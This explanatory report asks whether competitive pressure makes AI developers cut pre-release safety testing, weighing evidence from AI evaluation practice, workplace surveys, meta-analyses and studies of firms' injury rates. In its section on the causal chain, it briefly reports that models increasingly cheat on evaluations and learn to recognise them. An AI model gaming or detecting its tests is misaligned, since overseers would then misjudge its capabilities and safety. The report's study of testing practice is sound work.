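# Does schedule pressure make AI developers cut safety testing? The evidence from workplaces, software, accidents and AI releases

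## What is being claimed about AI release schedules, and what would count as evidence?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Before they release a new model, they usually test whether it can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards work. A common argument in AI governance is that competition pushes these companies to release models earlier and cut safety testing to do so. Because AI companies publish only part of what they know about their testing, people who make this argument often cite evidence from older fields, including surveys of workers, studies of software projects and regulators, and investigations into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

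The argument appears in both official and corporate documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines the risk more broadly, to include states as well as companies and deployment as well as development. The argument is persuasive partly because of the sums involved. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, money that the developers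 can recoup only by outpacing competitors.

Mills also reports the view that the threat of civil or criminal liability gives companies an incentive to make their products safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a real source of danger, but cautions that it does not always reduce safety and that researchers need to establish how it affects testing and timing in the setting they are assessing.

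### Three links

The claim packs three causal steps into one sentence:

1. Rivalry shortens schedules (the first link).
2. Short schedules reduce safety testing (the second link).
3. Reduced testing misses more hazards (the third link).

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Competition might not shorten schedules, for example. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model in which the advantage of being first can push firms to deploy too early, but the chance to learn from a rival's experience can make them hold back. Schedules can also shrink for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a promise to investors that a product will be out by the end of the quarter. Testing might suffer just as much in that case, but competition would not be the cause.

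A developer can shorten its release schedule without testing less. Suppose it used to take eight weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and now takes four. If it has also automated half its tests and doubled the computing power that runs them, it may test as much as before. It could also start testing earlier. Some outside evaluators want testing to happen during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model could do harm before it is released. A developer that took this advice could shorten its final round of tests and still do more testing overall.

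Dropping a test does not necessarily mean missing a hazard, because the test may duplicate another or may have stopped being informative. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them. If models do this on a test, dropping it loses less information than the hours saved would suggest. A developer with a generous schedule can also miss a hazard because nobody thought to look for it.

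Doubt about each link makes the whole chain less likely to hold. If each of the three links has an 80% chance of holding, provided the ones before it hold, the whole chain has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The size of each effect matters too. If rivalry leads a developer to release two days earlier and skip one minor test, all three links might hold and the consequence could still be small.

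### Kinds of pressure

*Production pressure* is pressure to put output, cost or delivery ahead of other goals, including safety. *Schedule pressure* is production pressure in the form of a deadline. A person or team is under *time pressure* when they have less time than the task seems to need. These often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A manager who tells a crew to spend less on maintenance creates production pressure without setting a deadline, and a nurse with too many patients is under time pressure without having a product to deliver. A team with six months of work and a launch date a year away has a deadline but is not yet under time pressure.

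A *safety shortcut* is skipping, shortening or weakening a step meant to prevent or detect harm. In AI testing, this could mean leaving out a test, running it on fewer examples, or testing an early version of a model and not repeating the test on the final one. Working faster is not a shortcut if the step still prevents or detects harm as well as before.

Researchers can measure pressure from outside or ask people whether they feel it. Outside measures can include overtime hours, cases per reviewer or, for AI, the *testing window*, which is the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. Researchers usually score felt pressure with a questionnaire, using statements such as "I do not have enough time to do my work safely". The two methods can give different results, because an experienced tester may be comfortable with a window that a new tester finds impossible. People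 who have taken a shortcut may also remember more pressure than there was, because pressure excuses the shortcut. But the number of days is hard to interpret without a measure of how much work had to be done in them.

### What testing before release involves

*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, explains the methods in plain terms. The institute, a British government body, wrote it before February 2025, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, so the details date from an early period.

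The cheapest method is automated. Testers give the model a large set of questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding hidden text on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe what the model can do and whether its safeguards fail. Human uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. All these methods share the problem of elicitation. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring it out.

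The AI Security Institute arranged its tests in tiers, which it called a work in progress. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round, with manual work and some expert red teaming, took one to two weeks. The most thorough round could take several weeks. A worrying result in a lighter tier triggered the next tier. A very short window would therefore tend to leave time for the automated tests but not for the slower ones, including the follow-up to a worrying result. The institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated testing alone.

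Testers need access to the model and information about it as well as time, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the three separately. Access ranges from "black-box", where evaluators send queries and read the answers, to "white-box", where they can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days; for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, two outside evaluators had less than a week. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find bugs in those tests and rerun them. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce false negatives, or dangerous capabilities that go undetected, which is the reverse of the third link. They also expect fewer false alarms, so extra time can show that a model is less dangerous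 than it first looked. But three weeks of slow, restricted access may be less useful than one week of good access, and Axios reports that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap.

The developer's own staff test its models and have the closest access to them. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, also run tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside testing: independent tests, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on realistic tasks. Some evaluators receive a version without safety measures, or can read the model's written reasoning. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay them, though never on condition of a particular result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish, so much of what the public learns about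 testing comes through the company being tested.

Government institutes are the third group. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes independent tests before and after deployment, in which developers take part voluntarily. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out reading this as a compulsory licence. More outside scrutiny may follow, since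 AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

Under these arrangements, a test can be missed for reasons unrelated to a deadline. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anyone counting tests per release would record a loss of testing there and might wrongly attribute it to the race between developers.

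### How to read the evidence

Most workplace studies of pressure are surveys, and their main result is a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It runs from −1 (one thing always falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (they rise in step). For example, suppose five crews with pressure scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 took 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 safety shortcuts last month. Both averages are 3. For each crew, we multiply its distance from the average pressure by its distance from the average number of shortcuts, counting distances below average as negative. The results add up to 2 − 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. We then divide by 10, the largest total that scores with this much spread could produce, to get *r* = 0.3.

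Crews under more pressure tended to take more shortcuts, though the crew under the most pressure took fewer than the crew with a score of 2. Squaring *r* gives 0.09, the share of the variation in shortcuts that goes along with pressure. In a large survey with bell-shaped scores, an *r* of 0.3 would mean that about 60 in 100 crews with above-average pressure also take an above-average number of shortcuts, compared with about 40 in 100 of the other crews. With only five crews, an *r* of 0.3 is almost no evidence that pressure and shortcuts are related. If the five shortcut counts were assigned to the crews at random, *r* would be 0.3 or more about a third of the time.

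Even a large and precise correlation between schedule pressure and shortcuts doesn't show what causes it. Pressure may lead to shortcuts, poor management may produce both, or shortcuts may cause rework that puts the crew behind schedule. If the same person reports both on one form, a bad mood can raise both scores.

A *meta-analysis* pools many such studies and gives larger ones more weight. If a survey of 100 workers finds *r* = 0.4 and a survey of 900 finds 0.1, the average weighted by size is 0.13. Many meta-analyses also correct for imprecise questionnaires, which raises the correlation. With a reliability of 0.8 for both measures (1 would be perfect), an observed 0.30 becomes about 0.38. It is worth checking whether a paper reports the observed or the corrected figure, and how widely the individual studies differ. Pooling removes much of the chance error but does not correct a flaw that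 all the studies share. If journals tend to reject null results, the average will also be too high.

Laboratory experiments can directly test whether time pressure changes how people work. The researcher randomly assigns some participants less time, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. These experiments are less realistic, though, because a volunteer with a twenty-minute task has no career or product at stake.

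In a *natural experiment*, a real event changes the pressure on some people or firms for reasons unrelated to their safety. Suppose a new rule imposes a deadline on some plants but not on similar ones. Safety shortcuts rise from 10 to 16 a month at the plants with the deadline and from 10 to 12 at the others. The plants with the deadline would probably have had an increase of 2 anyway, so the estimated effect of the deadline is 6 minus 2, or 4 shortcuts a month. This estimate is valid only if shortcuts would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but similar trends in the years before the rule make it more believable.

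Accident investigators can trace how a deadline affected particular decisions, using documents and sworn testimony that surveys don't obtain. But they study only cases that ended badly, and this *selection on failure* leaves out projects that had equally tight schedules and no accident. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, can also affect how they interpret old memos.

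Insider testimony is often the only available evidence of a company's reasons. For example, TechBriefly (2025) reported that OpenAI's testers had days for testing, down from months. Insiders can describe which tests a team dropped and what reason managers gave. But they may have grievances or loyalties, and each sees only part of the company.

The table matches each kind of evidence to the links it can test.

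| Kind of evidence | Rivalry shortens schedules (first link) | Short schedules reduce safety testing (second link) | Reduced testing misses more hazards (third link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey correlation | Rarely | Association only | Association only, if the survey also records accidents or defects |
| Meta-analysis | Rarely | Average association | Average association |
| Laboratory experiment | Only in games that imitate a race | Cause, in short tasks | Cause, in short tasks |
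| Natural experiment | Cause, if a rival appears for unrelated reasons | Cause, if an outside event moves the deadline | Cause, if an outside event changes the amount of testing |
| Accident investigation | Detail from one case | Detail from one case | Detail from one case with a known bad ending |
| Insider testimony | Motives as insiders saw them | Tests that insiders saw dropped | Only hazards that later came to light |

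## Do workers under production pressure behave less safely?

The claim that short schedules reduce safety testing (the second link) is a special case of the broader claim that people take less care when their employer is pushing for output. Psychologists have tested the broader claim mostly with questionnaires, in factories, mines, hospitals and offshore oil installations. Workers who feel more pressure report behaving less safely, but the association is weak on average and varies a good deal between workplaces. Most of the studies also can't show that the pressure came first.

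### How pressure could lead to unsafe work

The simplest explanation is overload. Workers have limited time and effort, and when a job needs more than that, they skip part of it or do it less well. *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate* (Lee, Tomas and colleagues, 2023) draws on the psychologist Robert Hockey's theory that people under strain protect the task that matters most to them and let less important ones slip. A packer who has to fill forty orders in the time for thirty will probably keep up the order count and stop changing gloves between orders, even if nobody tells them to ignore safety.

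Workers also try to infer what their employer really wants. The rulebook may put safety first, but a crew can see whom the supervisor praises and what happens when a safety check delays an order. If the fastest workers get the best shifts and nobody asks how they work so fast, the crew will take the rule less seriously. With experience, skipping a check can then come to seem harmless, because it saves time each time and rarely leads to an injury. Researchers call employees' shared impression of how much their organisation values safety the *safety climate*.

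Lapses of attention are different, because the worker means to act safely but fails. Psychologists call these lapses *cognitive failures*. They include forgetting which materials a task requires, getting distracted and dropping things. Checking one's own work takes mental effort, and a worker who is using that effort to keep up has less left for checking. Someone who cares a great deal about safety can still have these lapses, so reminding people that safety matters would probably do little to prevent them.

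Pressure can also keep people from reporting incidents. Reporting a near-miss takes time, may stop the line and can cost a crew its bonus, but an unreported hazard stays in place for the next person. Lee and colleagues cite a study of copper miners by Probst and Graso (2013) among the work that links high production pressure to more accidents and more failures to report them. If that is right, pressure makes the records that researchers would use to measure its effects less reliable.

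### What the surveys found

*A Cross-Level Investigation of Factors Influencing Unsafe Behaviors and Accidents* (Hofmann and Stetzer, 1996) studied 222 people in 21 teams at a chemical processing plant in the American Midwest. Individuals who felt overloaded reported more unsafe behaviour. So did people in teams with a poorer safety climate, or whose members were less willing to approach a colleague who was doing something unsafe. Teams with more unsafe behaviour also had more accidents. The study therefore links overload to unsafe behaviour and unsafe behaviour to accidents, but it measured overload for individuals and accidents for teams, and all the teams worked at one plant.

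*Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger survey, of 1,375 employees in 33 small and medium-sized organisations in fields such as construction, transport, energy and health care. Employees rated how often they ignored safety regulations, failed to use protective equipment or took risks to complete a task. They also rated production pressure, including whether their organisation focused mainly on production and treated everything else as secondary. Across employees, production pressure and risky behaviour correlated at 0.37. Across the 33 organisations' average ratings, the correlation was 0.60.

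The higher figure compares averages for whole organisations, and averages often correlate more strongly than individual scores because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Only 19% of the variation in risky behaviour lay between organisations, and the rest lay between colleagues in the same organisation. The correlation of 0.60 between organisations therefore accounts for only about 7% of all the variation in risky behaviour (0.60 squared, times 0.19). Colleagues also disagreed a lot about how much pressure there was. About 15% of the variation in their ratings of pressure lay between organisations, compared with 31% for safety climate. Staff may broadly agree on how seriously their company takes safety, even though some feel rushed and others don't.

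In this survey, production pressure and safety climate were almost unrelated across the 33 organisations (a correlation of −0.13), so an organisation could push hard for output and still have a strong safety climate. In organisations with an average safety climate, each extra point of production pressure on a seven-point scale went with 0.44 more points of risky behaviour on a five-point scale. In the fitted model, this figure was about 0.19 where the safety climate was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) above average, and about 0.69 where it was one standard deviation below. These figures are rough because there were only 33 organisations, but if they are approximately right, the effect of production pressure depends heavily on the organisation's safety climate.

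*Behaving safely under pressure* (Bronkhorst, 2015) found a similar result among more than 6,000 Dutch healthcare workers. Work pressure was the only job demand studied that was directly related to safety behaviour, and a good safety climate somewhat reduced the harm.

Lee and colleagues measured lapses of attention and other cognitive failures. They surveyed American workers recruited through an online platform in July 2018 and again a month later. Of the 575 who answered both times, 176 had hazardous jobs and could answer the safety questions. Production pressure correlated at 0.77 with cognitive failures and 0.59 with injuries. The association was stronger where people saw their colleagues worrying that their jobs would get worse, for instance by losing career prospects. Where such worry was low, an increase of one standard deviation in pressure was associated, through cognitive failures,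 with about 0.5 more kinds of injury, compared with 1.5 more where it was high.

These correlations are far larger than is usual in this field, and there are reasons to distrust them. The questionnaire listed 16 kinds of injury, and the average respondent reported almost six of them in the past year. Either these workers were injured unusually often or some of them answered carelessly, which would inflate every correlation in the study. The month between the two questionnaires doesn't establish the order of events either, because the second asked about injuries over the previous year, and most of that year came before the first questionnaire. Lee and colleagues also say that cognitive failures fully explain the connection between pressure and injuries, but the part their model left unexplained (1.21 kinds of injury) was larger than the part that ran through cognitive failures (0.94). Lapses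 of attention remain a plausible mechanism, but this survey is weak evidence for how much of the harm they account for.

### The average across studies

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 90 studies of safety at work. Its "work pressure" category includes production pressure, time pressure, workload, role overload and pressure to take shortcuts. It separates following mandatory safety rules from voluntary acts such as helping colleagues work safely or raising concerns. In the table, a negative correlation means that workers under more pressure behaved less safely. The corrected figures allow for imprecise questionnaires, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

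| Outcome | Level | Studies | Sample | Observed *r* | Corrected *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety behaviour | Individuals | 12 | 7,065 | −0.11 | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) |
| Following safety rules | Individuals | 7 | 2,771 | −0.15 | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) |
| Voluntary safety activity | Individuals | 3 | 872 | −0.17 | −0.22 (−0.32 to −0.12) |
| Accidents and injuries | Individuals | 15 | 21,109 | 0.06 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.14) |
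| Following safety rules | Groups | 3 | 182 | −0.32 | −0.38 (−0.56 to −0.21) |

For individuals, work pressure had the weakest correlation with overall safety behaviour of all the factors that Christian and colleagues pooled. The corrected correlation was 0.61 for safety knowledge, 0.49 for safety climate and 0.40 for management commitment to safety. How rushed workers feel is therefore a weaker predictor of how safely they behave than what they know about safety or what they think of their managers' attitude to it.

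The association also varies between workplaces. Christian and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations between pressure and overall safety behaviour run from −0.28 to 0.01, so the link with unsafe behaviour ranges from moderate to none. Another meta-analysis, *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), found that the kind of job demand that mattered most for safety differed by industry, while a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry. These differences are a reason not to apply a coefficient from construction sites to hospitals, let alone to AI laboratories.

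The estimate for groups is weaker than it looks. It rests on the 21 teams in Hofmann and Stetzer's chemical plant, 40 offshore oil and gas installations, and ratings by 121 managers and supervisors at a steel company. The steel company supplies two-thirds of the sample, and its supervisors rated both the pressure and the behaviour. For accidents at group level, the paper reports an observed correlation of −0.27 and a corrected one of +0.33. Correcting for imprecise measurement cannot reverse a sign, so one of them must be a misprint. The paper's discussion treats the correlation as positive, which would mean more accidents under more pressure, but it comes from only three studies.

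The correlation between pressure and individual accidents, 0.07, is close to zero, and more than three-quarters of the people in the estimate come from a single Australian survey of 16,446 employees by Barling, Kelloway and Iverson (2003). But we should expect a small correlation even if pressure does cause accidents, because accidents also depend on luck and the hazards of the job. Christian and colleagues put the correlation between safe behaviour and accidents at −0.31. If pressure worked only by changing behaviour, its correlation with accidents would be about 0.14 × 0.31, or 0.04. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with pressure affecting behaviour and behaviour affecting accidents, but it also means that most of the variation in injuries has other sources.

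### What a correlation of 0.20 looks like

Christian and colleagues found a corrected correlation of −0.20 between pressure and following safety rules, which is the same as a correlation of 0.20 between pressure and breaking them. Suppose workers' rule-breaking scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the worst fifth of workers, who score above about 58.4, count as frequent rule-breakers.

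A correlation of 0.20 moves the expected score by 0.20 standard deviations, or 2 points, for each standard deviation of pressure. Workers whose pressure is one standard deviation above average would therefore average 52, and those one standard deviation below would average 48. Scores within each group would still vary almost as much as among all workers, with a standard deviation of 9.8. On these assumptions, about 26 in 100 of the high-pressure workers are frequent rule-breakers, compared with 14 in 100 of the low-pressure workers.

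So a correlation that seems negligible can nearly double the number of workers in the least safe group, though about three-quarters of high-pressure workers still fall outside it. The observed correlation of 0.15 would put 24 in 100 high-pressure workers in that group, compared with 16 in 100 low-pressure workers. The correlation of 0.37 that Ghezzi and colleagues found between production pressure and risky behaviour would make those figures 31 and 10.

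None of these comparisons shows what would happen if an employer relaxed the pressure. If half of the 0.20 came from something other than pressure, such as bad management, the difference due to pressure would be between 23 in 100 and 17 in 100.

### Does time pressure differ from other demands?

Some psychologists divide job demands into two kinds. *Challenge stressors* are demands that people can see as worth meeting, because success brings a sense of achievement or a reward. *Hindrance stressors* just get in the way. Researchers usually count time pressure and a heavy workload as challenges, and unclear instructions, red tape and job insecurity as hindrances.

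Clarke used this division in a meta-analysis, *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012). Challenge stressors had almost no relation to following safety rules or to injuries, but were associated with slightly less voluntary safety activity and slightly more near-misses. Clarke had expected them to make people behave more safely. Hindrance stressors were associated with less rule-following, less voluntary safety activity, more injuries and more near-misses.

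If time pressure is a typical challenge stressor, the argument that deadlines lead to safety shortcuts is weaker. Being short of time would, on average, hardly change whether people follow the rules, and the harm would come from other features of a badly run workplace. Part of the −0.20 correlation in Christian and colleagues' meta-analysis could then come from its broad definition of work pressure, since workers who report pressure to take shortcuts are close to reporting that they take them.

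Other results suggest the opposite. Ghezzi and colleagues measured workload separately from production pressure, by asking how often the job required people to work very fast or very hard. Workload correlated with risky behaviour at 0.32, not much below the 0.37 for production pressure. Hofmann and Stetzer also found that overloaded workers reported more unsafe behaviour. Overload, meaning too much to do in the time available, is about as close as these surveys come to measuring time pressure.

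The effect of a heavy workload may depend on what people think their employer wants from them. In Ghezzi and colleagues' data, each extra point of workload was associated with about 0.33 more points of risky behaviour in an organisation with average production pressure. Their model implies an increase of about 0.47 where production pressure was one standard deviation above average, and 0.20 where it was one below. Two teams with equally little time could respond differently because one believes a late delivery is forgivable. The average effect over many such teams could easily be near zero in one meta-analysis and moderately harmful in another. This explanation fits the figures, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody in these studies changed workload and organisational climate separately. The evidence that time pressure alone makes workers less safe is weaker than the evidence about production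 pressure as a whole.

### Which way the errors run

In most of these surveys the same person reports both the pressure and the behaviour, so bad moods probably inflate the correlation. The wording of the questions can inflate it further. One of Ghezzi and colleagues' items on risky behaviour asks about taking risks to complete work tasks, which already implies some pressure. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that safety climate questionnaires correlated more strongly with injuries when they included items that measured something other than safety climate.

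Some evidence suggests that the inflation is modest. Christian and colleagues found that, for individuals, safety climate correlated slightly more strongly with injuries in medical and official records (−0.20) than with self-reported injuries (−0.13). If respondents' bad moods were producing the correlation, it should have been weaker for the recorded injuries. This check concerned safety climate, though, and may not hold for pressure. A few studies avoid the problem by design. For example, Saari and Lahtela (1979), whose work is in the meta-analysis, had an observer assess the pressure on 246 metalworkers and took the accident figures from records.

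Dishonest answers can instead make a real link between pressure and safety harder to detect, because scores bunch together at the safe end if nearly everyone claims to follow the rules. Workplaces that agree to take part in a safety survey may also be better run than those that refuse, in which case the survey would miss the worst ones.

A more serious difficulty is that only 12 of the 90 studies in Christian and colleagues' meta-analysis followed workers over time, so the others can't rule out that unsafe work creates pressure. Beus and colleagues found evidence for this kind of reverse effect. They separated studies that measured injuries before safety climate from studies that measured them afterwards, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) found the opposite, but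 it mixed individual and group results. Lee and colleagues also cite a review of longitudinal studies by Lesener and colleagues (2019), which favoured a model where job demands and burnout influence each other over one where the influence runs only from demands to burnout.

Reverse causation and poor management both tend to make the effect of pressure look larger than it is, but bias can occasionally make it look smaller. A company that slows production after a bad accident will have low pressure and a recent injury on record, and a manager who gives the most urgent jobs to the most careful people will make pressure look harmless.

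Underreporting of injuries is the one problem that could hide a large effect. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing incentives. If workers everywhere report the same fraction, workplaces can still be compared, although the smaller counts are noisier and weaken the correlation. But if workers under more pressure report a smaller fraction, the correlation could understate the effect of pressure.

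Suppose a high-pressure plant has 12 injuries in a year and a low-pressure plant of the same size has 8. If workers report a third of the injuries at the high-pressure plant and half at the low-pressure plant, both plants record 4, even though the high-pressure plant had 50% more injuries. If workers at the high-pressure plant reported a slightly smaller share, it would look safer than the low-pressure plant in the records.

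It is unclear whether underreporting is this lopsided in practice. If workers underreported most where the safety climate was worst, official records should show a weaker relation between safety climate and injuries than workers' own answers do. Christian and colleagues found a slightly stronger relation in official records, both for individuals and for groups, though the differences were within the range of chance. But workers who hide an injury from their employer may also leave it off a questionnaire that the employer helped hand out, so it would appear in neither source.

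## Do firms under financial pressure have more injuries?

Economists have studied pressure and safety by matching the injuries that employers must record by law with the company's accounts or the price of its product. In most of these studies, injuries rise when pressure does, often by 5% to 15%. They rise both when a firm is short of money and when demand for its product is unusually high. The reason is harder to establish, because companies rarely track what they spend on safety.

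### What injury records add

Studies that use injury records don't rely on the same worker to report both the pressure and the injuries, so a bad mood can't inflate both. Researchers can also compare the same workplace across years, which removes the effect of lasting features such as dangerous machinery. In the best studies, the pressure comes from an event that the firm's managers didn't choose. Employers keep the injury logs, though, so underreporting is still a problem. Economists therefore often check whether serious injuries, which are hard to hide, follow the same pattern.

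Financial pressure could lead to more injuries because people work more hours, they work faster, or the firm spends less on safety. Suppose a factory has 4 injuries in 100,000 hours of work. If it adds 10,000 hours and nothing else changes, we should expect 4.4 injuries, which is still 4 per 100,000 hours. An increase in injuries per hour must have another cause, such as a faster pace, weaker precautions, inexperienced staff or tiredness from longer shifts.

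Some precautions mainly cost money, and others mainly slow the work. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, give examples of both. A firm can replace steel hoisting cable with synthetic fibre, which recoils less but is more expensive. The aluminium company Alcoa limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles per hour to reduce collisions. A firm that is short of cash may put off buying the cable, whereas one with more orders than it can fill has the money for it but also has a reason to let the forklifts go faster.

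### Earnings targets

A listed company's share price can drop sharply if its profits fall even slightly short of analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, reasoned that firms that only just meet the forecast have often strained to do so. They compared firms that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share with firms that missed it or beat it by more. Their injury data came from the US workplace safety regulator and covered 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms.

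Firms that narrowly met their earnings forecast had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees a year, compared with 3.69 at other firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences between the firms, the gap was 5% to 15%. They put it at roughly 12% in their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

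Both heavier workloads and lower spending seem to play a part. At firms that just reached the forecast, a 10% increase in production per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries than at other firms. Injuries were also higher at those that had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, a broad category that includes safety. But production per employee rises whether people work faster or work longer hours, and the data can't separate the two. UCLA Anderson Review also reports a 2021 study by Raghunandan, which found that firms that just reached the forecast were nearly 14% more likely to commit "wage theft", such as denying overtime pay. This suggests that longer hours account for some of the injuries, but doesn't show how many.

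Caskey and Ozel infer the pressure on a firm from its reported earnings, which is the weak point of their design. A firm that pushed its workers hard and still missed the forecast by a cent counts as being under less pressure, which would make the estimated effect too small. But managers who routinely only just meet forecasts may also be careless about safety, which would make the estimate too large. UCLA Anderson Review describes separate research in which safety improved over the two years after private equity firms took listed companies private. That fits the idea that earnings targets harm safety, although new owners change many other things too.

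The gap was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Pressure to hit a target seems to do less harm where the firm itself bears the consequences.

### Shortage of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether injuries rise when a firm has less money to invest by linking official injury records from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 firms, covering about 25,000 workplaces. An increase in debt equal to 22% of a firm's assets (one standard deviation) was followed by 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to require a day off work. Future debt didn't predict injuries, so the injuries probably didn't cause the debt. But a firm's cash flow and cash reserves no longer predicted injuries once Cohn and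 Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

They then used three natural experiments:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for firms that had such profits.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets seized up, which hurt firms that had a lot of debt falling due.
- Between 2002 and 2009 the oil price rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130 and then fell to the $40s. This changed how much cash oil companies had for their non-oil workplaces.

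Each time, injuries fell where firms gained cash and rose where they lost it, relative to similar workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changes the injury rate by between 8.4% and 11.9% of its average. The 11.9% figure, from the credit crisis, looks too high because the coefficient in the paper's text implies about 9%. The actual changes were also smaller than these figures suggest. The tax windfall was only about 28% of a standard deviation, so the estimated fall in injuries was about 2.4%.

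None of the experiments is convincing alone. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms. In the credit crisis comparison, injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the effect of the tax windfall was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. Still, the three events affected largely different firms, so a rival explanation would have to account for three separate results.

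Longer hours are an unlikely explanation, because the study counts injuries per hour and adjusts for average hours per employee. The data can't show whether firms spent less on safety or made people work faster. Cohn and Wardlaw think lower spending is more likely, and safety managers told them that tight budgets were a major obstacle.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also reports that safety worsened after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control. However, Filer and Golbe (2003) found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the earlier sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. Debt could plausibly improve safety, because the threat of bankruptcy may force managers to manage more carefully.

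### Booming demand

If firms had more injuries only because they were short of money, injuries should fall when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested this using data on American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World markets set the prices of metals such as gold and copper, and no single American mine produces enough to change them, so a price rise is a change in demand that the mine didn't cause.

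In their model, a higher price for the mine's output affects safety in two opposite ways. It gives the mine more cash to spend on better equipment, but it also makes each hour of production more valuable, so stopping work for training or maintenance costs more. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger.

In the data, the cost of stopping work seems to matter more. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its workers worked 0.33% more hours in the next quarter and had 0.14% more injuries. Charles and colleagues also report 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker, which would mean about 11% more if the price doubled. Severe injuries rose too, so the result isn't only due to minor injuries, which workers may choose not to report. Future prices didn't predict current injuries, as we should expect if prices are the cause.

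These figures are hard to reconcile, however, because injuries per hour should have fallen if hours rose by more than injuries did. The study's treatment of quarters with no injuries may explain the mismatch. Zero has no logarithm, so Charles and colleagues add a small number before taking logarithms. When extra hours lead to a small mine's first injury, its measured rate rises sharply from near zero, and the method can show a higher rate even if each hour is as safe as before. The study is strong evidence that high prices lead to more injuries, but weaker evidence that they make each hour of work more dangerous.

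There are other signs that mines took less care. For each 1% rise in price, routine inspections found 0.13% more safety violations and 0.05% more violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the operator, but a busier mine also gives inspectors more to find. Inexperience also contributed. Injuries rose by 0.135% among workers with less than three years in the industry and by 0.056% among those with more. The data include hours and experience but not the pace of work or safety spending, so they can't show how much of the remaining increase came from each of those two factors.

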